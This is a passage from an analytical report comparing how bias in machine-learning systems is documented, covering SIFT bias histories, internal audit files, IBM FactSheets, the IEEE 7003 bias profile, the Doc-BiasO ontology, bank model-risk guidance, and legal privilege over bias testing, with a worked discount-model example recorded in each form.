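The first model's results also contradict the entry. Sex was not one of its inputs. If the other features had carried no information about sex, the model would have selected women and men at nearly the same rate, and the ratio would have been close to 1 instead of 0.79.

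The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have run a different test from the one they describe, tested the wrong columns, or written down the wrong result. A reader of the log can't tell which, because the log contains neither the test results nor the threshold. If it had included the five tiny p-values, a reviewer would have seen the mistake at once.

Dodwell and colleagues acknowledge that even a correctly run test of pairs would miss some proxies. Suppose half the women in a dataset have both of two features and the other half have neither, while half the men have only the first and the other half only the second. Half of each sex then has the first feature and half has the second, so neither feature alone helps predict a person's sex, although the two together determine it exactly.

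Real cases are usually more complicated. A dozen features may each be too weakly related to sex to fail the test in a small sample, yet together predict it well. SIFT's data record can store such a joint proxy once somebody has found it, but the standard check doesn't look for joint proxies. Dodwell and colleagues rely on later checks of the model's outputs to catch the effects. In the example, those checks caught the gap between the sexes but couldn't show which features had caused it.

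The same later checks cover one attribute at a time. Since the five simulated features depend on both sex and marital status, the largest gap was probably between single women and married men. Team B didn't compare those two groups.

### Whether the log does its job

Dodwell and colleagues want a bias history to contain, by the end of a project, the precise nature of any bias, the step at which the team first detected it, the algorithm that helped, and how well the algorithm worked. The company should also be able to find out quickly who was responsible for developing the model and deciding to use it.

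The second log meets the middle two aims by recording that the bias appeared after training and that adversarial debiasing reduced it. It does not show the nature of the bias, because step 4 lists all three sensitive attributes although only the ratio for sex was out of range. It records the effect of the mitigation only as "TRUE", which would be correct whether the ratio had risen to 0.81 or to 1.00.

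The seven fields don't include the measured value, the threshold, the date or the person responsible. A team can put these under "Details", but a program can't reliably search or compare free text. A line such as "sex: 0.79 before, 0.88 after, accepted range 0.8 to 1.2" would have made step 4 more useful, but the designers didn't include one in their own example. Other SIFT records might hold some of the missing information. For instance, the project record has a general "metadata" component, but the paper doesn't specify that it should hold names or dates.

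SIFT is supposed to create accountability because whoever moves a project to the next stage has, in the paper's words, "effectively weighed the risks". If the log doesn't name that person, readers can't tell who weighed them.

The log also omits whole decisions. Before Team B trained its model, it carried out a second risk assessment and decided to continue. Dodwell and colleagues mark that stage for logging, but the log goes straight from the check for marginalised groups to the trained model. It also has no entries for the choice of sensitive attributes, the last risk assessment or the approval from legal and compliance. A company that later had to explain why it had gone ahead would find that the log records program runs well but people's decisions poorly.

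These gaps would be easy to fill, since the format doesn't depend on this particular list of fields. It needs one entry for each step, in a fixed order, with the same fields every time. A reader can see from the order alone that the survey data passed the company's test and the trained model then failed it, which a table of final results can leave out.

### Learning from past projects

The main benefit that Dodwell and colleagues expect is that later teams will do less work. When a team starts a project, SIFT compares its description with those in the database. It removes very common words, reduces the others to their basic forms, turns each description into a list of numbers, and calculates the cosine similarity between lists:

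similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists. If the numbers are word counts, the result is 0 for descriptions with no words in common and 1 for those that use the same words in the same proportions. The search also returns the bias histories of the matching projects. A person then checks whether the matches are relevant. This removes false matches but can't recover a project the search missed because its team wrote "special offers" instead of "discounts".

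Copying from an old project saves time but also repeats its omissions. Team B reused Team A's list of sensitive attributes, which didn't include age. Neither team checked for age bias, although age was one of the model's inputs and a company might well worry about denying discounts to older customers. Google's dataset creators had a similar problem when they reused finished data cards and carried over the mistakes in them.

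The success field could also mislead later teams. Dodwell and colleagues call it "key" in deciding whether to reuse a mitigation, though they warn that another method might work better in a different project. A team worried about marital status would see that step 4 lists it among its attributes and has "TRUE" under success, but would not know that debiasing had moved the ratio for marital status only from 0.82 to 0.83.

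SIFT deletes the records of terminated projects after a period set by the company. In the example, the period is a year and Team B came back after six months. If it had waited 13 months, Team A's history would have been gone. The rule removes the records of projects stopped because of bias, which are among the most instructive, but keeps those of successful projects. Over time, the company's database would make bias look nearly always fixable.

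Dodwell and colleagues expect reuse to lower costs in the long run, but admit that early projects will cost more because there will be little to copy. They suggest filling the database with existing projects at the start. They have no figures for the early costs or the later savings. The Team B example can't provide any, because the researchers invented the teams, the consultations and the time saved, and only the calculations are real.

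Public evidence that anyone has used SIFT is hard to find. *System to Integrate Fairness Transparently (SIFT)*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases. That is only weak evidence that SIFT hasn't been deployed, because a company could use such a system internally for years without telling the OECD. Subhabrata Majumdar, one of the five researchers, presented the design at a conference, according to AI Loves Data's *Subhabrata Majumdar*, but that isn't evidence of deployment. Until a company publishes a real bias history, outsiders can't tell whether busy teams would write fuller entries than the designers did.

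## Audit files, factsheets, bias profiles and shared vocabularies

In SIFT, the team that builds a model also writes its bias history. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a separate team of auditors inside the company compile the record before the product launches. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led the papers on model cards and datasheets respectively.

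### An audit file for a photo booth

The audit has five stages. Raji and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

| Stage | Main documents | In the photo booth example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, the company's ethical principles, ethical review, social impact assessment | Low stakes, mostly inconvenience and excluded customers |
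| Mapping | List of the people involved, map of the system, notes from interviews, first list of possible failures | The booth may not work for autistic people, or for people whose culture has different norms about smiling |
| Artifact collection | Audit checklist, datasheets, model cards | The model card shows that people could mistake a smile for happiness, and the datasheet shows skewed training data |
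| Testing | Results of tests designed to make the system fail, chart of risks | The detector works less well for some groups, and photographs of faces raise privacy concerns |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis, plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report | Train on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, explain how the company stores photographs |

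The auditors write the ethical review and the social impact assessment. Ideally, the product team writes the datasheets and model cards as it works. If these are missing, the auditors can either write them or tell the product team to write them late. The two teams together write the plan for fixing problems.

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. The auditors rate each risk as high, mid or low according to how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. A booth that ignores some people's smiles might fail often but do little harm. The paper's other example is a tool for identifying children at risk of abuse, where even a rare failure could leave a child in danger.

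The auditors estimate severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. They estimate likelihood partly from how often a failure occurs in testing, but these tests use inputs chosen to make the system fail. A detector that misses 30 of 100 deliberately difficult smiles won't necessarily miss 30% of customers' smiles. The auditors would also need to test the system on ordinary customers to rank the risks properly.

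The example datasheet probably has two figures reversed, which could mislead an audit. It describes CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used to train Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector. Raji and colleagues report that 14.2% of the people in it are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but lighter-skinned celebrities dominate the collection. They suggest adding pictures of underrepresented groups, so a team that trusted the datasheet would add more lighter-skinned faces and make the skew worse.

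The design history file is the closest equivalent to SIFT's bias history. US law requires makers of certain medical devices to keep such a file, with the reviews, tests and changes at each stage of design. The AI version, which borrows this idea, would point to all the documents needed to reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors collect datasheets and model cards along the way as evidence.

Raji and colleagues provide templates for most of the documents in their photo booth example, but not for the design history file or the summary report. Readers can see what an ethical review might look like, but not how the history file would record a series of decisions. Both of their example projects are imaginary, so they provide no evidence of how long an audit takes or whether a product team would cooperate.

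### What a supplier declares

Factsheets are for the customers of an AI service, which may combine several models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research proposed them in *FactSheets* (2018). They based the idea on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a company declares that its product meets certain requirements, usually based on its own testing. Industries such as telecommunications use these declarations.

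The proposed questions cover a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data and models). The bias questions come under safety and cover mitigation in much more detail than a datasheet or model card does. For each dataset, suppliers describe how they checked for bias and what they found. If they tried to reduce it, they name the technique and report the measured bias before and after, along with any changes in other performance measures. They answer similar questions about the service itself.

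Arnold and colleagues write that recent work on datasheets and model cards inspired their proposal for factsheets, although the first version of their paper came out before model cards did. This is direct evidence that a public form influenced a more detailed record of bias work. But factsheets were also meant for customers, so this doesn't show that datasheets led to internal records.

Two fictional services illustrate the form. One checks whether a fingerprint matches the person it is said to belong to, and its supplier gives these answers.

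| Subject of the question | Supplier's answer |
|---|---|
| Known bias and other risks | Works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, and not at all for people without fingerprints |
| Redress for people who are harmed | None |
| Checks for bias | Tested on the company's employees and other office workers in the building, with no systematic differences seen |
| Bias remediation | None |
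| Monitoring for changes in performance | "Proprietary" |

The supplier tested for bias among office workers, although it expected manual labourers to have trouble with the service. The test had some value because it covered younger and older adults, men and women, and a range of skin tones, but it couldn't show how often the service would lock out manual labourers. The supplier also reports an equal error rate of 3.7% on a public dataset, but doesn't break it down by group. This is the error rate at the setting where the service wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people at the same rate.

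Even so, a careful customer, such as a construction company, could see from the factsheet that it should test the service on its own workers before buying. Arnold and colleagues let suppliers answer "proprietary" to protect commercial secrets. That answer is less helpful, but it at least shows the customer that the supplier is withholding something.

Suppliers can add test results to a factsheet but can't remove them, and any change to the service requires a new version. This is much safer than SIFT's design, which apparently lets someone alter an old entry without any record of the change. But the rule protects only results that a supplier has entered. If the fingerprint company tested 50 builders, disliked the result and left it out, the factsheet would still look complete.

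### Different readers, different fields

IBM soon gave up on a single form for everyone. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, argued that a person who checks models before release needs details of data cleaning and bias measurements, while a business manager mainly wants to know whether the model is doing its job. They proposed seven steps for designing a suitable form:

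1. Ask the intended readers what decisions they make and what information they need.
2. Ask the people who build and run the model what they can provide.
3. Write a template.
4. Try filling it in.
5. Have the people with the relevant knowledge fill it in properly.
6. Ask readers whether they could do their jobs with the result.
7. Repeat the process for other readers.

A dedicated factsheet team runs the process. Richards and colleagues report that IBM had used the method to produce factsheets for nearly two dozen models for tasks such as translation, weather forecasting and predicting crop yields. IBM itself supplied the count and judged the factsheets useful.

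Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) provide better evidence in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*. They followed a healthcare AI organisation for three months as it documented four models, and interviewed six people who made the factsheets and ten who read them. The study observed real use, but all three researchers worked at IBM and had helped design the method.

The organisation finished two factsheets in that time, one for models that help investigators find relevant passages in insurance policies and one for a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital. The teams spent 39 hours on the first and 33 on the second. One person tried to save time by skipping the interviews with readers, and the team then had to rewrite much of the document.

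Nine of the ten readers preferred the factsheets to their previous documentation. They liked having everything in one place, with links to further details and the names of people to ask. One copied a paragraph into a document for a client. The study didn't test whether the factsheets helped anyone notice or reduce bias.

The published template for the insurance models has one field for bias and fairness. A regulatory specialist who read the finished factsheet wanted more about known risks and what the team had done to reduce them. A researcher wanted a definition of bias, and a data scientist wanted the history of the models' evaluations. A good bias history would have included much of this. The 2018 proposal had asked teams to report bias before and after mitigation, so a team that designs its own form can leave out a valuable question even when most readers like the result.

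IBM later built factsheets into its commercial governance software, watsonx.governance. Arnold and colleagues had expected software to collect most of the facts as people built a service. Richards and colleagues advise teams to decide which answers should come from a tool and which from a person. Software can save a bias measurement each time someone retrains a model, but the team still has to write down its reasons.

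Teams in the healthcare study gathered much of their information by holding meetings and searching through old documents, which took a lot of their time. The study therefore isn't evidence for automatic collection. Software might have saved some of that work, but showing that would require comparing teams with and without it, preferably in a study by researchers outside IBM.

### The IEEE bias profile

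IEEE (2025) published its standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, on 24 January 2025 and offers it for free. The standard's central record is the bias profile. It also covers processes for dealing with bias, including how to choose data for checking a system and how to define the uses the system is suitable for.

*Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the bias profile as a record of everything an organisation has considered about bias in a system. It includes decisions about how to identify bias, risk assessments, and strategies for reducing the risks. The organisation that creates or runs the system keeps the profile from the first design until it retires the system.

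Organisations start by identifying the people who influence the system and the people it affects. For SIFT's discount model, the first group would include the marketing team and the lawyers, and the second would include customers who never receive an offer. Considering those customers early might have prompted someone to check for age bias, which both of SIFT's imaginary teams overlooked.

The organisation then assesses how bias could harm each group and checks whether its data represent everyone affected, especially marginalised groups. DLA Piper also mentions recording decisions about which data to include or exclude. Recording exclusions is useful because later readers may have no other way to learn which data the organisation left out.

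These assessments can go out of date in two ways. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a shop that mostly served students starts attracting pensioners. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, such as when a rise in interest rates makes borrowers with the same income less likely to repay. Organisations are expected to monitor both and update their risk assessments.

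If a team overwrites the old assessment with each update, nobody can later see what the team knew when it launched the system. A useful bias profile therefore needs dated versions, with the reason for each change.

Neither IEEE's description nor DLA Piper's summary gives a numerical limit on bias, such as the 0.8 to 1.2 range in SIFT's example. Omitting a limit is sensible for a standard that covers everything from medical tests to shopping recommendations. Arnold and colleagues argue that no fairness threshold applies in every context, and Raji and colleagues leave open how close to equal a model's results must be. Without a limit, however, an organisation could keep an excellent bias profile for a system that treats some people badly.

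The standard also uses "bias" more broadly than most of the forms do. IEEE's working group aims to reduce harmful bias and to optimise "productive bias", which guides a system's recommendations and decisions. A lender's model, for instance, is supposed to favour people who are likely to repay. Recording which preferences are intentional helps later readers distinguish choices from accidents. But a team may call a disputed preference "productive" and stop examining it, so the profile should also record who benefits and who loses.

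The profile's origins seem largely separate from those of datasheets. *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the University of Nottingham research institute whose staff included the working group's former chair, describes a seven-year project. It traces the standard to an IEEE ethics initiative that began in April 2016, almost two years before the first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets". The working group could still have borrowed from datasheets later.

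Evidence that the standard is used comes mainly from Modulos, a software company with a commercial interest in it. *Contributing to IEEE on Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes how Modulos helped shape the standard and built it into its AI governance platform. This suggests that a commercial product exists, but not that customers keep good profiles with it. A completed profile from a named organisation would be much better evidence, but none seems to be public.

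*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes a similarly named "Data Bias Profile", which documents bias in data quantitatively and links each kind to suitable remedies. It could supply numbers for IEEE's record of decisions. The paper also calls for a shared set of terms for data bias and for others to expand and test the proposal.

### A bias that a program can look up

Russo and Vidal (2024) had already built such a vocabulary, Doc-BiasO, in *Leveraging Ontologies to Document Bias in Data*. It is an ontology, so each term has a definition and named links to other terms that a program can follow. Its 389 classes, or categories, include kinds of bias, measures, datasets, tasks and harms. About 81% of the classes come from existing vocabularies, so records can link to data that other organisations already describe in those terms.

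The central record is a bias evaluation, which links a measure of bias to the document that defines it, the dataset it was applied to and the model's intended task. Russo and Vidal give the example of popularity bias, where a recommender system favours already popular items over those that appeal to smaller groups. Their example doesn't name a dataset or task, so the last four entries below are invented.

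| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bias | Popularity bias |
| Application | Recommender system |
| Measure | Gini coefficient of the in-degree distribution |
| Harm | Erasure |
| Document | A paper that defines the measure |
| Task | Suggesting accounts to follow |
| Dataset | Four social media accounts and their followers |
| Result | 0.375 |

An account's in-degree is the number of links that point to it, in this case its followers. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the followers are divided:

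G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of followers of account i, n is the number of accounts and x̄ is the average number of followers. Suppose three accounts have one follower each and the fourth has five, so the average is two. The absolute differences between all ordered pairs add up to 24, and G = 24 / (2 × 16 × 2) = 0.375. If every account had two followers, G would be 0. If one account had all eight followers, G would be 0.75, the highest possible value for four accounts.

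A program can search these records using SPARQL, a query language. In the published example, one query returns the definition of popularity bias and another returns the three measures of it in Doc-BiasO. With enough completed records, a researcher could also search for every dataset on which somebody had measured popularity bias, or every recommender system that still lacked such a measurement. Croissant's bias field contains free text, so a program would have to infer that "famous artists dominate" and "niche musicians are rarely suggested" may describe the same problem.

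The usefulness of the search depends on the quality of the records. Doc-BiasO defines 51 kinds of bias but has only 24 specific measures, which come from three case studies, so many of the biases probably have no measure yet. A query can also return two numbers that aren't directly comparable. For example, 0.75 is the highest possible Gini coefficient for four accounts but not for 4,000.

Formal names also have to match exactly. As printed, the query that should return the formula for the Gini measure selects a value called "formalization_1" but stores the formula under "formal_1". That column would therefore be empty, although a reader could easily guess the intended name.

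Russo and Vidal intend the vocabulary for researchers and practitioners who document AI systems, but don't assign the work to a particular role. They checked its syntax and logical consistency, and ran test queries to see whether it returned the expected answers. They say nobody outside a research environment had evaluated it. The tests show that the vocabulary works as software, but not whether a busy developer would choose the right kind of bias from its list of 51.

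### Fixed categories and careful thinking

A developer who has to choose a bias from a list may stop looking once something fits. Russo and Vidal share this concern, and warn that standardisation and automation could make matters worse if people lack experience, knowledge of the subject or a good reason to take care. They also stress that bias depends on context and that software can't do the whole analysis.

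The vocabulary links biases to harms so that people who document a bias also consider what it could do. Users are expected to add terms from their own work. The links could help a beginner, but they could also lead someone to accept the listed harm without looking for others. For example, a developer who accepts "erasure" as the harm of popularity bias in an online shop might not consider that small sellers may lose income.

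Raji and colleagues recommend that audit checklists avoid yes/no questions and ask engineers to describe how they assess ethical risks. Gebru and colleagues had made the same change to the datasheet, but most participants in Heger's study still gave thin answers. Auditors have an advantage over a form because they can interview the engineers and ask follow-up questions.

Richards and colleagues avoid rigid categories by letting each organisation design its own factsheet. This probably makes each factsheet more useful to its readers, but two organisations may record different things, or describe the same thing too differently for anyone to compare. An organisation that doesn't want to discuss bias could also leave it out.

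Fixed fields seem least harmful for facts such as the group, the measure, the result and the date. Entering 0.79 in a field called "disparate impact ratio" doesn't discourage a developer from thinking, and it lets a later team find the number. The reasons for a decision need free text, because no list can anticipate them all. Researchers could test how much the categories matter by giving some teams a list of biases and others a blank page, then comparing the problems they find.

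### Checking the file from outside

An internal record can be detailed because few people will see it, but that also makes it hard to check. Outside auditors can usually test only a system's outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in Gender Shades. Companies often protect their training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets, so an outsider can't confirm that a team tried a remedy it reports or that the results in its file are complete.

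Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors have access that outsiders lack, can find problems before a product harms anyone, and produce documents that third parties can use later. They also admit that internal auditors share the company's interests, and that an audit could become a way to manage its reputation. They point out that internal audits in industries such as aviation and finance are only one part of a larger system of checks. Their argument is convincing for finding problems early but weaker for accountability, because the company decides whether anyone outside sees the audit file.

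The law firm DLA Piper presents the IEEE standard as a way to promote transparency, and in the same article offers "privileged" bias testing. Legal privilege can protect confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure, even in a lawsuit. This protection may encourage a company to test more honestly, but it can also keep the results from the people the system treated unfairly.

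Arnold and colleagues wanted factsheets to be voluntary at first and expected customers to pressure suppliers that didn't publish them. They thought third-party certification might follow, but probably only for the highest-stakes uses and for areas such as regulated business and government. In the meantime, they wanted standard tests customers could repeat. The fictitious fingerprint company lets anyone test its service through the same interface customers use, although no third party has done so. Such a test can check the current version's error rates, but not what happened to an earlier version.

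IEEE's standard allows more scope for inspection. IEEE says it is meant to provide "certification-oriented processes" that help organisations explain their use of bias to users and regulators. An independent certifier could compare a bias profile with the company's code, data and test results without making any of them public. The certifier would also have to look for tests that the company ran but left out of the file, which is much harder than checking those it included.

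## The same case recorded in each form

The records below describe the discount project in the SIFT paper. A company surveys some of its customers about a new service, trains a model on their answers, and uses the model to choose who gets an early discount. Dodwell and colleagues leave out many details that a datasheet or a bias profile would include, so the records fill the gaps with invented details, shown in italics.

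### Four records of one discount

A datasheet for the survey and marketing data might contain these answers.

- Purpose: to train a model that predicts which customers will adopt a new service early.
- Sampling: a survey of existing customers. *The company invited 400,000 people and 45,222 replied. Nobody checked how they differed from the rest.*
- Source: the survey answers came from the customers. The company bought the marketing data, which includes segments built from social media, online browsing and purchases.
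- Consent: *customers agreed to the use of their survey answers "to improve our services". The company doesn't know what anyone told them about the bought data.*
- Subpopulations: *the data include 2,200 single non-white women, among other groups.*
- Uses to avoid: *setting prices or credit limits.*

The model card starts where the datasheet stops.

- Model: logistic regression (a simple statistical model for yes/no predictions), *version 2*, with adversarial debiasing.
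- Intended use: choosing which existing customers get a promotional discount. *Not for deciding who may buy the service.*
- Metric: the disparate impact ratio, because the company's standard procedure for marketing models specifies it.
- Results: a ratio of 0.88 for sex. *The model misses 31% of the women who would adopt early, 22% of the men, and 36% of the single women.*
- Mitigation: adversarial debiasing.

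The reason given for the metric comes from the paper and is weak. It shows that somebody else chose the metric, but not why equal rates of discounts matter more than equal error rates. With the invented figures, the model passes the company's test but still misses women more often than men.

An unusually careful team might put these entries in its bias history.

- Step 2, pre-model: chi-square test. *The segment "home improvement" is a proxy feature for sex. We kept it because dropping it cost two points of accuracy.*
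- Step 4, model-involved: disparate impact check. The ratio for sex is 0.79, below the limit of 0.8.
- Step 5, model-involved: *reweighing, which gives some groups' records more weight in training. Success: FALSE. The ratio is still 0.79.*
- Step 6, model-involved: adversarial debiasing. Success: TRUE. The ratio is now 0.88.

The bias profile would continue after the launch.

- People affected: customers who get the discount, *and customers who never learn that it exists*.
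- Data left out: *home addresses, because they can reveal race*.
- Decision to launch: *the head of marketing approved it on 3 March and accepted the higher error rate for women because the stakes were low*.
- Monitoring: *the team checks the ratio every quarter. In September it fell to 0.77 after a campaign brought in younger customers, and the team paused the offers.*

### Field, free text or no place

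In the table, "Field" means the form has a question or slot for the fact, even if the answer is prose. "Text" means developers could fit the fact into a broader answer, and "None" means nothing on the form calls for it. The bias history column leaves out SIFT's other records. The last column is based on IEEE's and DLA Piper's descriptions of the standard, so "Field" there means that one of those descriptions names the subject.

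| Fact about the discount model | Datasheet | Model card | Bias history | Bias profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company sampled customers | Field | Text | None | Text |
| Whether customers consented | Field | None | None | None |
| Number of customers in each group | Field | Text | Text | Field |
| Intended and excluded uses | Field | Field | None | Field |
| Errors by group | None | Field | Text | Text |
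| Reason for the metric | None | Field | Text | Field |
| Why the team kept a proxy feature | None | None | Text | Field |
| Mitigation that failed | None | None | Field | Text |
| Mitigation that worked | None | Field | Field | Field |
| Order of the checks and changes | None | None | Field | Text |
| Who approved the launch | None | None | Text | Text |
| Monitoring after launch | None | Text | Field | Field |

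The public forms record more about where the data came from, what customers agreed to and what the model is for. The clearest example is consent, which only the datasheet has a question about. SIFT prompts its specialists to explain how the company vets data it buys, but their answer goes into a guide for teams, not the log. A company could therefore have a complete bias history but no record of whether its customers knew they were being sorted by their browsing.

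The internal forms record more of what the team did and in what order. On the model card, the discount model seems to have needed only one remedy, which worked. A later team that read only the card might spend a week on reweighing before learning what the first team already knew.

Error rates by group don't fit this division. They are the most direct evidence of one kind of bias, but only the model card has a field for them. A team using SIFT could fill in all seven fields at every step without calculating an error rate for women.

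The internal forms record responsibility less well than their purpose suggests. Both could hold the name of the person who approved the launch, but neither the bias history's field list nor the descriptions of the bias profile include a field for it. The four forms together have fields for 11 of the 12 facts, all except the approver's name.

The questions on the forms cause these gaps, regardless of who reads the answers. Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets internally, so a datasheet needn't be public. A team might answer the consent question more frankly in a private datasheet, but the form would still have no place to record the failed reweighing.

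### Precursors in time

Whether datasheets and model cards were precursors of the internal records depends partly on the record. Gebru and colleagues posted their draft on datasheets on 23 March 2018, and Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards later that year, so both forms are older than SIFT, which dates from 2020.

The IEEE project is older than either. AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* dates it to 17 February 2017, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) also says it was approved in 2017. IEEE's own page gives 21 September 2023, which is probably the date of a renewed authorisation, since the 2020 paper already listed the project as approved.

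The project dates from 2017 and originally aimed to help people certify how they had worked to eliminate "negative bias" from their algorithms. This is already close to a record of the work rather than a description of the finished product. But the bias profile may be more recent than the project, since the working group could have added it at any point before IEEE approved the standard in December 2024.

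Banks had detailed instructions for internal records well before that. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development and those recently retired. For each model, the inventory was to cover:

- its purpose, its expected use and any restrictions on use
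- its inputs and outputs
- the names of the people responsible for developing and validating it
- the dates of completed and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid
- any exceptions to the bank's policy

Banks also had to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it would fail. Those who chose a model were to record the information behind their choice. People with enough independence and authority to force changes were to challenge the model, which the regulators called "effective challenge". The regulators expected developers to undervalue documentation, so they told banks to give developers incentives to write it. The employee in Heger's study who complained that nobody rewarded paperwork was describing the same problem.

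If the company in the example had been a bank, its inventory would have named the people who developed and validated the discount model. Regulators didn't recommend including who approved the launch, in this case the head of marketing, or the model's errors by sex. They defined model risk mainly as harm to the bank, such as financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation. They told banks to document "data proxies", meaning data used in place of something unavailable, not inputs correlated with race or sex.

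On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new version sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It leaves out generative and agentic AI and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still recommends an inventory, clear responsibilities and a record of exceptions, among other practices (KPMG, *Model Risk Management*). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which it had issued more than twenty years before anyone proposed a model card.

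### Precursors in citation and in function

Dodwell and colleagues cite the public forms mostly as related work. They write that a company's existing datasheets, factsheets and model cards "can inform or enrich" its project records. They also cite the model card paper when describing a check that compares current data with recorded statistics about the training data. In the invented example, this check could have revealed the arrival of younger customers before the ratio fell to 0.77. The design draws on the public forms, but much more on computer security.

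Gebru and colleagues say their work influenced model cards, a Google data card, IBM's factsheets and a version of the Dataset Nutrition Label that borrowed some of their questions. Each describes a dataset, model or service for the people who might use it, and none is a running log of bias work.

The contents provide a stricter test than the citations. Three of the bias history's seven fields have rough equivalents on a model card:

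| Bias history | Model card |
|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes under consideration | Evaluation factors |
| Program that checked for bias | Metrics |
| Program that tried to reduce it | Mitigations |

The bias history's fields for the step number, the phase of the project and the success of each mitigation have no equivalent in the datasheet, and its seventh field is for anything else. The bias history has no fields for the datasheet's questions about consent, funding or licences. Dodwell and colleagues call the bias history novel and say that developers haven't traditionally tracked whether a mitigation worked.

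The three shared fields are poor evidence that one form was derived from another, because any record of bias work has to identify the groups, the test and the remedy. People with similar problems can create similar records independently. SIFT's database of projects looks at least as much like a bank's model inventory, but the paper's reference list includes no bank guidance.

Datasheets and model cards are therefore "precursors" of SIFT only in the sense that they came earlier. They could supply facts to a bias history, but its design wasn't based on them, and the evidence that they shaped the bias profile is even weaker.

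### What a number can replace

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that most well-known frameworks for documenting data are qualitative, and argues for measured profiles. In the discount case, a program could have calculated how strongly each marketing segment was correlated with sex and put the results in a table. The program would have flagged "home improvement" even if nobody on the team had thought to write about it.

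The program couldn't have supplied the team's reason for keeping the segment. The consent answer needs prose too, because what the company may reasonably claim customers accepted depends on the exact words they agreed to. Replacing those words with "Consent: yes" would make the record easier to search but nearly useless.

The failed mitigation needs both a structured field and a written explanation. A later team can search the field for "FALSE" to find every project in which reweighing didn't work. It has to read the explanation to learn whether the method failed because the sample had too few women, because of a proxy feature, or because somebody ran it incorrectly. Without the explanation, the team may reject a method that would have suited its own data.

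Prose also has the practical advantage of letting the writer be vague. "We took steps to reduce disparities" is true of the discount model and would be hard to use against the company. "0.79, below the limit of 0.8" is more useful to the next engineer, but also to a lawyer opposing the company.

### A frank log in court

Suppose a woman who didn't get the discount sues the company. Her lawyers learn from the model card that the ratio for sex is 0.88 and that the company used debiasing. They learn from the bias history that the first model failed the company's own test, that one remedy didn't work, and that the team knowingly kept an input correlated with sex.

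Those entries might help the company, because a team that measured a problem, tried two remedies and fixed it looks more responsible than one that never checked. But the entries also show what the company knew and when. A manager who has seen a log read out in court may tell the next team to record less.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. Company lawyers could easily see that as a reason not to publish one. Mitchell and colleagues also let companies withhold private information and proprietary training methods, and they acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. A careful company can publish a card that contains only true statements but omits embarrassing facts.

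Another way to limit the danger is to put lawyers in charge of the testing. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in California ruled that the software company Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data in a class action over employment discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had curated it and used the results. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the ruling with earlier decisions on AI material, so companies can't assume that everything they generate about a model is protected. A magistrate judge's order also doesn't bind other courts.

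Lawyers already give employers similar advice. An article in the National Law Review recommends starting every significant audit with counsel, then writing non-privileged summaries for regulators. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns that sharing a privileged bias audit with all of a company's top executives, or with an outside AI vendor, can destroy the privilege. It advises sharing the audit only with people who need to know.

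That advice is hard to combine with SIFT. Engineers write the bias history as an ordinary part of building a model, and any later team in the company can find it by searching for similar projects. Lawyers could restrict access to protect the log, but then the next team couldn't learn from the failed reweighing, and that kind of sharing is the main benefit of the design. If everyone can read the log, the company will have a harder time arguing that it is confidential legal advice.

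Legal privilege also lets a company publish flattering test results and withhold unflattering ones. Unless the company must publish every test, outsiders should expect the published results to be better than the full set.

A sensible compromise would divide the record by content. Engineers would share the measurements, dates, remedies and technical reasons in an ordinary log, and lawyers would keep a separate file for their opinion on whether a ratio of 0.79 was unlawful. A court could still obtain the log, which is a drawback. But a company can't get credit for its efforts if it refuses to show anyone the record of them.

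HR Law Watch notes that several jurisdictions require impact assessments that employers may have to disclose to regulators or to the people affected. It suggests that lawyers look for ways to share summary results while protecting the legal analysis behind them.

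## Which records laws and public buyers require

Until recently, no rule required developers to cover bias in a model card. Several governments now require records of AI systems, but few require results for each group of people, and the public won't see the most detailed records. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who records what | Who can see it | Results by group | Status |
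|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: a technical file on data, design and testing | Authorities; buyers get instructions | Yes | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers: model documentation and a summary of training content | Authorities and developers who build on the model; the public gets the summary | No | Since 2 August 2025 |
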